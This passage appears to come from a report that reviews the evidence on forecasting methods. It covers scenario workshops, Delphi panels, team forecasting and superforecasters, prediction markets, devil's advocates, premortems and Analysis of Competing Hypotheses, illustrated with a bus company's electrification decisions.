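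Bodin and colleagues gave a questionnaire on decision-making style to 170 participants before and after scenario workshops, and to 44 people who didn't take part. On a five-point scale, participants' scores for intuitive decision-making rose from 2.9 to 4.0 and their scores for rational decision-making fell from 3.8 to 2.7. The other group's scores on these two styles barely changed. The researchers see the participants' change as a move towards more creative thinking. But the "rational" score measures agreement with statements such as "I double-check my information sources to be sure I have the right facts", and agreeing less with that is not obviously an improvement.

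The 44 people in the comparison group were volunteers who had scored only 3.0 for rational decision-making at the start, so the two groups differed before any workshop. Participants also filled in the second questionnaire at the end of the work session, when they may have wanted to please the organisers. The study therefore gets a grade of D. It also measured what people said about their decisions, not the decisions themselves.

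### Robust plans

Defenders of scenario planning would say that most of this criticism misses the point. According to *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021), they hold that there are so many possible futures that people can judge them only by plausibility, not probability. On this view, a workshop succeeds if the group leaves with a plan that would work in several possible futures, which is a reasonable aim even if the group can't say which one will happen.

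Doing without probabilities altogether is harder. In the bus company's table, buying in two stages looks best because it avoids large losses in every future. But suppose the company learns that slow grid connections are 90% likely, and that cheap and expensive batteries are equally likely. The diesel plan then has an expected cost of £116 million, against about £121 million for the two-stage plan. The two-stage plan may still be worth the extra £5 million as insurance, but the company needs the probabilities to know what the insurance costs. Even when probabilities are left out, people still have a view of which story is most likely, and Tetlock's experiments suggest that the exercise distorts that view.

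Researchers could test the claim about robust plans without waiting 30 years, using a design like that of *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017). Its participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and high uncertainty, using a decision tool that presented either scenarios or forecasts. A test of workshops could randomly assign teams to a full workshop or to an equally long planning meeting without scenarios. The researchers would then run each team's plan through a computer model of thousands of futures that no team had seen, and compare how far it fell short of the best plan in each. Goodwin and colleagues' experiment included a small test of this kind, since the students also had to divide production between the six products. Those who had read scenarios made worse production decisions, mainly because their forecasts were worse.

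*Integrated strategic forecasting*, which presents work by the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus, proposes combining the two approaches, using scenarios to explore what could happen and crowd forecasts to estimate which futures are more likely. For the bus company, this might mean asking forecasters whether the grid operator will connect its first depot within 18 months. Their forecasts would help the company decide when to order the other 150 buses, and the company could later score the forecasts.

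No known trial has randomly assigned people to a full scenario workshop and then scored their forecasts of real events. The closest is the Good Judgment Project's test of the QUEST lesson, which improved accuracy but was a short online course. Derbyshire and colleagues estimate that a proper test of the whole method would need several hundred knowledgeable people working in similar teams for several days. An organisation that already plans workshops for many of its teams could get some evidence with much less effort by drawing lots to decide which teams go first, then having every team forecast the same questions before the rest have their turn.

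## Delphi panels, averaging and team discussion

Scenario workshops rely on face-to-face discussion, whereas a Delphi panel uses anonymous questionnaires. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s because they thought discussion led expert committees into error. In *The Delphi Method*, Dalkey (1969) wrote that the person who talks most sways the group, although how much people talk has little to do with how much they know. He also wrote that members spend much of a meeting on their own interests and give in to pressure to agree.

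Panels usually produce numbers, so they are much easier to test than workshops, but most of the tests used students and quiz questions. The best evidence about groups that forecast real events comes from the Good Judgment Project, whose teams could talk as much as they liked.

### How a panel works

Gordon's *The Delphi Method*, a guide for organisers with the same title as Dalkey's report, sets out four rounds. Suppose the bus company that has to replace 200 diesel buses wants to know how many months the grid operator will take to connect its first electric depot. It recruits five experts and never tells any of them who the others are. Gordon says most panels have 15 to 35 members.

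In the first round, each expert gives a number. In the second, they see the range of answers, and those with the highest and lowest answers reconsider or explain them. The manager of another bus fleet, who said 16 months, writes that their depot took 15. An engineer who said 40 writes that the area needs a new substation. The organiser summarises these reasons for the third round, in which anyone can reply to them, perhaps by pointing out that work on the substation has already started. In the fourth, the experts read the replies and give their final numbers. The panel's forecast is the average or the median of these. Many experiments have used only two rounds and shown the experts only numbers, without reasons.

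### Averaging, and what a second round adds

Suppose the experts answer 16, 18, 22, 34 and 40 months, and the connection then takes 20. They missed by 8.4 months on average, but their average answer, 26, missed by only 6. With squared errors, the gain from averaging follows an exact rule:

average squared error of the members = squared error of their average + spread

where spread is the average squared distance between the members' answers and their average. Here 124 = 36 + 88. Averaging therefore never does worse than the typical member on this measure, and it gains most when members disagree. It can't remove an error that everyone shares. If all five had said 40, their average would have been just as wrong as they were.

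The experts who said 18 and 22 each missed by 2 months and beat the average, but the company couldn't have known beforehand which experts would do so. The median, 22, also missed by 2 months. Dalkey points out that a median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the group.

Now suppose the organiser reports the average of 26 and asks everyone to answer again. The table shows three possible results.

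| | Round 1 | Only the two worst move | Only the three best move | Everyone adopts 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet manager | 16 | 16 | 22 | 26 |
| Planning lawyer | 18 | 18 | 24 | 26 |
| Depot builder | 22 | 22 | 26 | 26 |
| Energy consultant | 34 | 28 | 34 | 26 |
| Grid engineer | 40 | 30 | 40 | 26 |
| Average | 26 | 22.8 | 29.2 | 26 |
| Error of the average | 6 | 2.8 | 9.2 | 6 |
| Gap between highest and lowest | 24 | 14 | 18 | 0 |

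The forecast improves if the consultant and the engineer move towards the group, and gets worse if they hold firm and the other three give way. If everyone adopts 26, the company has the same forecast it had after the first round, and three of the five members are further from the truth than before. A second round helps only when the worse estimates move more than the better ones. That could happen if people who know little notice they are far from everyone else, while people who know a lot stick to their answers.

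In RAND's experiments, Dalkey found that people who kept their first answer had usually been more accurate than those who changed it. The changes were mostly towards the group's median, with a weaker pull towards the true answer. Dalkey couldn't explain this weaker pull, but thought that seeing the group's answers might lead people to use knowledge they hadn't used the first time.

### RAND's experiments of 1968

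The students in these experiments came mostly from the University of California, Los Angeles. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions that could be checked in an almanac, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Each person answered alone, saw the group's median and the range covering the middle half of its answers, and then answered again.

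First answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000, but second-round answers were much closer together. The group's median became more accurate on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and became less accurate on 51, so 64% of the changes were improvements. Accuracy improved only slightly, much less than agreement did. Groups that started out very accurate on a question tended to become slightly less accurate in the second round.

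Asking people to think again without showing them anything new did not improve accuracy. One group that answered again after a day improved on nine questions and got worse on nine. Another, after half an hour, improved on four and got worse on seven. When Dalkey drew random groups of different sizes from the pool of answers, larger groups had more accurate medians, and the error was still falling at 29 people, the largest size tested.

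RAND also compared questionnaires with discussion. Ten graduate students, in two groups of five, answered some questions by each method, and the questionnaires gave the more accurate answer on 13 of 20. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in four. In another experiment, 23 people saw the median and quartiles of the group's answers and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved the group's median on eight questions and worsened it on four. The discussion then improved it on nine and worsened it on eight.

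Dalkey also describes a study by Campbell that used real forecasts. Graduate students predicted 16 economic indicators over a short period, some through a Delphi panel and some by whatever method they liked. The panels were more accurate on 13 indicators and the other students on two. The students then met to discuss four or five of the indicators. Discussion made the forecasts worse in seven of nine cases for groups that had already done a Delphi, and better in six of nine for those that hadn't. Perhaps the Delphi groups had already shared most of what they knew, and talking only added the usual distractions.

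### Delphi against its rivals

Rowe and Wright collected the later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi panels were more accurate than a plain average of separate estimates in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage for Delphi over other structured methods.

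How strongly the count of studies favors Delphi over discussion groups depends on which studies are included. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) excluded two studies that had not measured the accuracy of numerical estimates. In the remaining studies, Delphi was more accurate than discussion groups in three, less accurate in one and tied in two. Counting wins also gives a narrow win the same weight as a large one.

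Graefe and Armstrong then ran their own test, randomly assigning 227 University of Pennsylvania students to 44 groups, 11 for each method. Most groups had four to six people. Each group answered ten questions about percentages. For example, they were told that 4.1% of Americans were 65 or older in 1900 and had to estimate the figure for 2000. More accurate groups earned more money, and in the markets the best traders earned more.

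| Method | What the group did | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Answered twice by computer, seeing the others' numbers and comments in between | 5.62 |
| Nominal group | Wrote down answers alone, talked, then wrote down answers alone again | 5.92 |
| Prediction market | Traded contracts with play money, and the last price was the group's answer | 7.07 |
| Ordinary meeting | Talked and settled on a group answer | 7.21 |

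Before the experiment, Graefe and Armstrong consulted eight experts, who together ranked Delphi first and meetings last. The results matched, except that nominal groups beat markets, which the experts had not expected. The differences between the four methods could easily be due to chance, but with 11 groups per method, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference between any two of them. On single questions, Delphi clearly beat meetings twice and never clearly lost, while markets clearly lost three times and never won. Delphi was also the only method that clearly improved on a plain average of its members' first answers.

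Students liked the methods that let them talk and disliked the prediction markets, which they found hard to use. Delphi members reported the most disagreement but also the most confidence in their group's answers, while people in ordinary meetings had the least confidence. Dalkey thought from experience that groups accept a Delphi result more readily than a consensus from a meeting. Acceptance matters to an organisation that needs people to act on a forecast, but it has no clear link with accuracy.

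This evidence is grade B at best, and students answering quiz questions differ from expert panels in ways that could favour either method. The students mostly had the same general knowledge, so they had little to learn from one another, whereas a panel on grid connections might include someone who knows the operator's backlog and someone who knows the planning rules. The students also had no boss in the room, so they had little need for anonymity. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy. Rowe and Wright think that a Delphi run as its inventors intended, with proper experts and fuller feedback, might beat the laboratory version.

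This has not been shown. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied their review, notes that validation studies are few and often leave out how the panel worked. Averaging also doesn't remove experts' shared assumptions and professional interests. In a 1974 critique for RAND, Harold Sackman argued that experts and laypeople often give indistinguishable answers in Delphi studies.

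### Numbers and reasons

Gordon considers the arguments for extreme answers one of a panel's main products, whether or not the group agrees. Those arguments can be useful to planners, but there is much less evidence that circulating reasons makes the final estimate more accurate.

RAND twice had groups share their reasons as well as their numbers. In the experiment with ten graduate students, the questionnaire groups were most accurate in the second round and got worse after that. That experiment had no comparison group that saw only numbers. In a later test, some students whose answers were far from the rest had to explain them, and their group saw a summary of the explanations before the third round, while the others saw only numbers. Sharing reasons did not improve accuracy.

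However, the students were sharing opinions and could not look anything up. Dalkey accepted that factual information might have a different effect. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, the Delphi groups could write comments and improved on their first answers, but no group did the same exercise without comments for comparison.

The first year of the Good Judgment Project's tournament offers a rough comparison on real events. Some randomly assigned groups saw only how other people's forecasts were spread, while teams could exchange arguments and news articles. Mellers and colleagues found that seeing the spread helped and that working in a team helped more. Among people who had taken no forecasting lesson, forecasts from the middle two weeks of a question's life scored 0.40 for those working alone, 0.39 for those who saw the spread and 0.33 for teams, on the doubled scale, where lower is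 better. Team members also had a lesson in working together and saw their team's score, so the difference isn't entirely due to exchanging reasons. But they could find and share facts, which RAND's students couldn't.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Agreement is a useful sign of accuracy before people have seen each other's answers. In RAND's first rounds, a group's typical error rose in proportion to the spread of its answers. People's ratings of their own knowledge or confidence, averaged over the group, also helped indicate accuracy. The median answer was typically off by about 15% when the average rating was at least 3 out of 5 and the answers were close together, and by a factor of more than five when the rating was below 2 and the answers were very far apart.

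Agreement is a less reliable sign of accuracy after feedback. Second-round groups had larger errors than first-round groups with the same spread of answers, because members had moved towards each other more than towards the truth. In the bus company's table, the panel reaches full agreement but is still six months out. Sackman called the agreement that Delphi produces "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". Dalkey suggested telling people only where they stood in the group, for example that 80% of answers were lower than theirs, to give them a reason to reconsider but no number to copy.

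The spread of a panel's answers also understates how unsure its members are. RAND asked some students for a range as well as a best guess. When Dalkey combined the ranges, the result was on average three times as wide as the spread of the best guesses. Five experts who all say "about 20 months" may each believe that 12 or 35 is quite possible. A panel that wants to report its uncertainty should ask every member for a range or a probability. It is less clear that this also improves the central estimate. It seemed to in RAND's first trials, but Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found no significant difference between ranges and single best guesses.

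In several RAND experiments, the students who rated themselves highest were never more accurate as a group than all the students together, so keeping only the most confident panellists is unlikely to help. The Good Judgment Project instead chose its best forecasters by their scores, and that group was more accurate than the rest.

### Teams and superforecasters

In its second year, the project randomly assigned people to work alone or in teams of up to 15, with or without the probability lesson. It also put the top 2% from the first year, 60 people it called superforecasters, in five teams of 12. The table gives the average scores on the doubled scale, where lower is better, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

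| Second-year group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no lesson | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, lesson | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no lesson | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, lesson | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, the lesson lowered the scores of people working alone by about 8%, and teamwork lowered them by about 18%. Compared with people who had neither, people with both scored 28% lower and the superforecasters scored about 50% lower. Among people in teams, the lesson made no consistent difference in the first or last week.

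The evidence that ordinary teams are more accurate than individuals is grade A, though the advantage is smaller in Hauenstein and colleagues' re-analysis, which allows for people's choice of questions and timing. Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick*, compared teams with individuals among 982 of the project's forecasters and also found teams more accurate. A regression discontinuity analysis, which compares similar people just either side of a cut-off, supported this. The researchers then used software to sort the teams' conversations by topic. Teams that cooperated more and talked explicitly in probabilities did better, but this is only a correlation, since nobody assigned teams to do so.

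Laboratory research had suggested the opposite. Horowitz and colleagues cite a review by Kerr and others in which groups were more prone to bias than individuals in most experiments. The project's teams, however, avoided much of what Dalkey disliked about meetings. They worked through a website and never had to agree, because each member submitted a separate forecast and the team's score was the median of its members' scores. They also learned how to criticise each other constructively. In some ways they were closer to a nominal group than to a committee, so their success isn't evidence for ordinary meetings in which a manager asks everyone to agree on one number.

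The superforecasters' results get a grade of D because the project chose them for their past scores. If their first-year results had been luck, they would have slipped back towards the average in the second year, and they didn't. Mellers (2015), in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions*, reports that this held for two years in a row. That is good evidence of skill, but it doesn't show how much the elite teams added to it. The superforecasters also worked far harder, answering 95 questions each, compared with 61 for ordinary team members, and making 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.6. People who return to a question more often will catch more news about it. To separate the effect of the teams from the effect of selection, the project would have had to assign some top forecasters to elite teams at random and leave the rest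 where they were.

Selecting forecasters seems to improve an organisation's accuracy much more than training them, but it takes longer. The project could pick its 60 forecasters only after more than 1,500 people had forecast for most of a year on questions that had since been settled. A department choosing among 30 analysts on the basis of a dozen settled questions would mostly be picking the lucky ones. The training lesson takes about 45 minutes and doesn't require a track record.

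### Combining forecasts, and markets

Averaging takes less effort than either, because it needs no lesson or track record, only several people who write down their forecasts before they talk. But a simple average of probabilities is usually too cautious when people know different things. Suppose an event initially looks 50% likely, and two analysts each learn a separate fact that doubles the odds. Each forecasts 67%, so their average is also 67%. Someone who knew both facts would multiply the odds by four and forecast 80%. If both analysts had learned the same fact, 67% would be right.

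The project's best formula therefore moved the combined forecast away from 50%, a step known as extremising. It also gave more weight to better forecasters and less to old forecasts. Tetlock and colleagues list these adjustments among the reasons the project beat the simple average of the crowd. The right amount of extremising depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps, so an organisation would need many settled questions to set it. Too much extremising produces the overconfidence that the project's training tried to reduce.

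Prediction markets combine forecasts through trade. A contract might pay $1 if the event happens, so someone who thinks the chance is 70% should be willing to pay up to 70 cents for it. The market price serves as the group's probability. According to Satopää and colleagues, who analysed the project's second-year markets, prices reduced noise, as simple averaging does, but also reduced bias and drew out information.

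Markets have less of an advantage over a well-made average of polls than over individual polls. Graefe and Armstrong describe a study of the Iowa Electronic Markets, where people bet on US presidential elections. Across five elections, market prices were closer to the result than individual polls 74% of the time. But when other researchers averaged the polls and reduced the leads to allow for typical swings before election day, the advantage disappeared. Graefe and Armstrong's own markets had about five inexperienced students trading for an hour, so they are weak evidence about large markets with real money. Mellers and colleagues had 705 people trading in markets in the second year but left the results out of their paper, so it doesn't show whether 60 superforecasters would have beaten a market of several hundred ordinary traders.

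### What happened to the forecasts of 1964

Most applied interest in Delphi comes from technology. *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) described the first well-known panel. Its 82 members, who included the writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke and the physicist Dennis Gabor, forecast scientific and technological advances to the year 2000 and beyond. Organisations have since run thousands of Delphi studies.

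Gordon later looked back at the results and listed successes including organ transplants, automated translation, synthetic proteins, desalination of sea water and central data banks. The failures included controlled nuclear fusion, a general immunisation against disease, limited control of the weather, a crewed landing on Mars and a world population below six billion in 2000. RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) also counts artificial organs and oral contraceptives among the predictions that came true.

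This record is very hard to score, although it sounds respectable. The panel's job was to say when things would happen, and Gordon's list gives no dates. Automated translation counts as a success whether the panel expected it in 1975 or 2015. Some items were hardly forecasts, since US regulators had approved the first contraceptive pill in 1960, and "more reliable weather forecasts" was almost certain to come true. The population figure is listed among the "big misses", but the true number was only just over six billion, so the size of the miss depends on how far below six billion the panel's figure was. Gordon calls the review cursory and had helped to run the study it grades. This is grade D evidence.

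A fair check would compare the panel's median date for every event on the questionnaire, including the dull ones, with the date it happened, if it has. If the panel had no general bias, about half of the events would have happened earlier than the median date and half later. The check would also need a baseline, such as the dates a group of well-read laypeople would have given in 1964. Without one, nobody can say whether 82 eminent people and several rounds of questionnaires did better than one person extending trends. Recent expert panels on AI are hard to judge for the same reason, and also because most of the dates they forecast haven't arrived.

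Supporters also cite a sales forecast that Basu and Schroeder described in 1977, in which a Delphi panel of a company's managers came much closer to actual sales than the company's earlier forecasts had. Unlike most technology forecasts, this one could soon be checked against real results. But it is a single case without a control group, and the years the panel forecast may have been easier to predict. Companies whose panels missed badly also had less reason to publish the results.

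### Whether panellists become better forecasters

A Delphi panel is a procedure, so its gains could disappear when the panel disbands. No known study has followed panellists to see whether they later forecast real events better on their own. RAND came closest, with an experiment in which students answered 20 almanac questions and, after each one, learned both the right answer and the group's answer. Their first, unaided answers improved over the set, but their revised answers and the group's median did not, because feedback and averaging had already removed the errors that the students were learning to avoid. The experiment had no comparison group, so the improvement may have come only from seeing the right answers.

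Studies of face-to-face groups provide better evidence. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt argued in *Why groups perform better than individuals at quantitative judgment tasks* (2012) that groups do well partly because discussion makes each member more accurate. Stern, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *How Much Group is Necessary?*, tested whether that improvement lasts after the group disbands. In their first experiment, 183 students estimated distances between European capitals. In the second half, some worked in groups of three throughout, some discussed one distance and then worked alone, and some worked only alone.

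Before the single discussion, those students' estimates were off by 48% on average. Their next estimate was off by 30%, and the eight after that by 32%, although they were now working alone. They improved about as much as students who kept meeting, while those who never talked hardly improved. Nobody told any of them the right answers. A second experiment, in which 252 students estimated the weights of objects, gave the same overall result.

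The students learned the scale of the distances. Someone who knows that Germany is about 900 kilometres long can, in a few minutes, correct a person who thinks that European capitals are typically 5,000 kilometres apart. Students did not get better at ranking the distances from short to long, though *G-I transfer in multicue judgment tasks* (2020) reports that discussion can improve this kind of knowledge in other tasks. For forecasters, the equivalent of scale may be a base rate. An analyst who believes that one government in five falls in a typical year could learn the true frequency from a colleague and use it from then on. That is a guess, because nobody has run the experiment with forecasts.

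The lasting gains also went to the weaker members. In the groups that met once, the least accurate student's error fell by 33 percentage points and the middle one's by 12, while the best student's barely changed. Some of this may be an artefact of how the researchers formed the groups, which was based on students' earlier scores and not entirely random. But the least accurate students who worked alone improved by only about 5 points. An organisation that wants panel members to learn as well as forecast might therefore mix experienced and inexperienced people. A panel of equally good specialists may still forecast better than any one of them, but they will probably have less to learn from one another.

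## Red teams, devil's advocates and premortems

Averaging forecasts can't remove errors that everyone in a group shares. Several methods try to catch these errors by having people deliberately argue against the group's view. Organisations often call all of these methods red teaming, but they work differently. Most of the experiments used students and invented problems, and hardly any scored forecasts of real events.

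### Who does what

| Practice | Who does what | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | One member argues against the view the group favours, whatever that member really thinks | Agreeing before anyone has looked for faults |
| Second team | A separate team starts from opposite assumptions and writes its own judgment | An assumption so familiar that the first team no longer notices it |
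| Premortem | The whole team imagines that its plan has failed and lists the causes | Overconfidence, and doubts that people keep to themselves |
| Analysis of Competing Hypotheses | An analyst rates every piece of evidence against every explanation on a list | Collecting only the evidence that fits a favourite explanation |
| "Consider the opposite" | One person, alone, asks how the opposite conclusion could be true | Judging evidence less strictly when it supports one's own view |

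Suppose a bus company is about to order 200 electric buses. A devil's advocate would tell the board that the grid connection will be late. A red team might assume that batteries will stay expensive and write a rival plan. In a premortem, everyone would imagine that three years from now the buses are standing uncharged in the depot, and spend a few minutes explaining why. Armies also use "red team" to mean the people who play the enemy in a war game, a form of role-play.

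All of these are procedures, so any gain would probably last only while a group is using them.

### What counted as a good decision

The usual evidence for devil's advocacy is Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis. It also covered dialectical inquiry, in which the critic has to offer a counter-plan as well as objections. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006), in *Information Sampling and Group Decision Making*, cite it as evidence that such techniques generally improve group decisions. Its relevance to forecasting depends on how the experiments judged decision quality.

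According to Schweiger and Finger (1984), much of the research comparing the two techniques used a laboratory task in which people learn to predict an outcome from several cues. For example, they might see three figures about an imaginary company, predict its sales, find out the answer and repeat this for other companies. *Effects of the expert, devil's advocate, and dialectical inquiry methods* (Schwenk and Cosier, 1980) also looked at prediction performance. This evidence is closer to forecasting than most of the evidence on red teams, and would get a grade of B. But Schweiger and Finger called the earlier results equivocal, and their own suggested that the order in which people saw the material could affect the outcome. Business cases about strategy have no known right answer, so studies that use them have to rely on someone's rating of the recommendations.

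Another problem, raised by Greitemeyer and colleagues, is that every member received the same facts in the early experiments on groups. A devil's advocate may therefore have helped only by making each person think harder about what they already knew. Earlier studies had found this benefit for people who read a written critique on their own. In a real meeting, members know different things, and pooling that knowledge is much of the reason for meeting.

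### Assigned and sincere dissent

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, thinks that assigned critics are a poor substitute for people who really disagree. In Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), Nemeth describes two experiments. In the first, participants sat in fours, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. The messages they saw from the others had been written in advance. Each participant favoured a low award and saw that two of the others agreed. The fourth either agreed as well or argued for a high award. Some participants believed that the dissenter was giving a personal opinion, and others knew that the experimenter had asked for the dissent, but the arguments they read were identical.

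Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

In the second experiment in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and each participant then suggested solutions. In the three devil's advocate conditions, the others knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned argument, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. None of these conditions improved the number or quality of solutions. Sincere dissent improved both, even compared with an advocate who was known to agree with the assigned argument.

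These experiments get a grade of C. Balanced thoughts about an injury claim don't guarantee a fairer award, and finding more solutions to a management problem isn't the same as forecasting more accurately. A fixed script makes the comparison easier to interpret by keeping the arguments equal, but it may understate how well devil's advocates work, because a live one can respond and attack the weakest part of a particular plan.

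Nemeth's explanation is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part, since there is no point in trying to change that person's mind. Forecasters have a simpler reason to treat assigned critics and sincere dissenters differently. An assigned critic may turn up facts that matter, but the objection itself is not evidence because the critic would object in any case. Suppose that ten in every hundred border crises lead to war. An analyst assigned to argue that war is coming will write a good case for it in all hundred, so the existence of a good case leaves the chance of war at 10%. A sincere dissenter speaks up only when something looks wrong. If dissenters do so before eight of the ten wars, and in nine of the ninety crises that end without war, a dissent raises the chance of war to 8 in 17, or about 47%.

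### When each member knows something different

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps a group to pool its knowledge. Groups of three students had to choose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. Candidate C had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. The researchers divided the facts so that each student saw three good and three bad points for C, and four good and two bad for each of the others. A group could identify C as the best candidate only by pooling its members' facts.

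The students first chose a candidate alone, and the researchers used those choices to form the groups.

| Members before the discussion | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|
| Had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, but nobody preferred C | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

Disagreement helped even when everyone was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. The comparison between the last two rows is less clear because the researchers couldn't assign students to prefer C, and those who preferred it despite seeing misleading facts may have been better judges.

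Greitemeyer and colleagues tried to get the same benefit by assigning the disagreement. They had 28 groups of three make four choices, such as which flat to rent, and for the first three they divided the facts misleadingly, as in the pilot study. In half the groups, each member argued for each option in turn, for three minutes at a time. These groups mentioned more of the facts that only one member knew (44%, against 38% in ordinary discussions), but their decisions were no better. On the three misleading problems, the two kinds of group combined chose the best option only 7% of the time.

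In 64 of the 84 discussions of those problems, all three members preferred the same wrong option before they began talking. When a group started with a majority, it chose the majority's option 91% of the time. With so few groups, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a moderate benefit, so it is weak evidence that assigned advocates never help.

In *Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013), where the facts were again divided between members, groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues expect the benefit to shrink when the facts people start with are more misleading, which may explain why Greitemeyer and colleagues found no benefit.

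Two further experiments suggest that an assigned critic works best alongside real disagreement. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Having a member who disagreed was better than having a devil's advocate at preventing groups from seeking out information that favoured the option they already liked. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly divided money between two options. Groups were less inclined to keep backing a losing option if their members had disagreed at the start and they also had a devil's advocate.

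An organisation can't order people to disagree sincerely, but it can find those who already do by having everyone write down a probability before a meeting. The person whose estimate is furthest from the rest is a sincere dissenter, and the chair can ask that person to speak first.

### Premortems and considering the opposite

A premortem asks everyone on a team to assume that the project has failed and to name its weaknesses. Klein (2007) writes in *Performing a Project Premortem* that many projects fail because people who know about a weakness are reluctant to mention it during planning. In a premortem, mentioning a weakness is no longer disloyal, because everyone has been asked to do it.

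Supporters of premortems often quote a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington. As Collins quotes it in *The premortem*, imagining that an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. That figure doesn't measure how well people judge whether the event will happen. A team can list a dozen good reasons for failure and still be badly wrong about its likelihood.

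Collins also describes an experiment by Veinott and colleagues (2010), in which 178 students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak. The researchers compared a premortem with other ways of evaluating the plan, including listing its pros and cons and listing only its cons. The premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then suggested solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence recovered most in the premortem group.

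The experiment gets a grade of C because nobody knows how confident the students should have been. If a plan has a 30% chance of failing, a team that raises its estimate from 10% to 40% after a premortem improves its expected Brier score by 0.03. But a team that starts with a correct estimate of 30% and raises it to 55% worsens its score by about 0.06. A vivid account of failure could cause this second kind of shift, much as Tetlock's experts came to believe too strongly in the scenarios they had worked through.

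Asking people to consider the opposite is a smaller version of the same idea. In two experiments by Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), this instruction reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible, which is what most organisations rely on. One experiment tested how people judged evidence about an issue they already had strong views on. The researchers measured bias in how people handled evidence, not forecast accuracy.

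PsyBlog, a popular psychology site, cites a 1995 study by Hirt and Markman as a test of the devil's advocate. Participants encouraged to think of several solutions were less susceptible to bias. That exercise is closer to considering the opposite than to facing a critic, so the study provides little evidence about devil's advocates.

Two existing study designs could help settle whether premortems improve forecasts. Gandhi (2021) used tasks with verifiable outcomes, including predictions about basketball play-offs (937 people) and fantasy football (708). After listing their reasons, participants could do more research and change their predictions. The comparison conditions included imagining success, which is a useful control because any pause for thought might help a little. In *Improving Planning*, a master's thesis, 52 Army cadets worked in teams on six short field exercises, using a premortem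 for half of the exercises and the standard military method for the rest. Teams carried out their plans straight away, which tested each plan.

### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed Analysis of Competing Hypotheses to stop analysts from settling on one explanation too soon. After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, a 2004 US law required agencies to use structured techniques like this one. An official US handbook calls Heuer's method "highly effective" for large amounts of data, but cites no evidence.

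The analyst lists every possible explanation and all the important evidence, then draws a table with explanations as columns and evidence as rows. The analyst rates each cell from −2 (the evidence clashes strongly with the explanation) to +2 (it fits very well), removes evidence that fits every explanation equally, and adds up only the negative ratings in each column. The explanation with the total closest to zero ranks as the most likely. Finally, the analyst checks whether the ranking depends on a few doubtful items, reports the conclusions, and lists future signs that would change them.

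Ignoring the positive ratings can rank a weakly supported explanation above one that fits most of the evidence. Suppose the bus company wants to know why the grid operator has stopped answering its letters. Four clues fit a staff shortage very well and one clashes strongly with it, for a total of −2. If the operator instead lost the application, three clues are neutral, one fits slightly and one clashes slightly, for a total of −1. The method therefore ranks the lost application higher.

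In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the method on 50 UK intelligence analysts, most of them fairly new to the job. Half of them, chosen at random, took their scheduled course in the method and then had to use it on an invented problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked and took the course afterwards.

The problem concerned a detainee from a region with four tribes. The analysts knew each tribe's size and how common each of 12 characteristics was within it. For example, 10% of the Acanda were under 40, compared with 90% of the Conda. They also knew which of these characteristics the detainee had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe.

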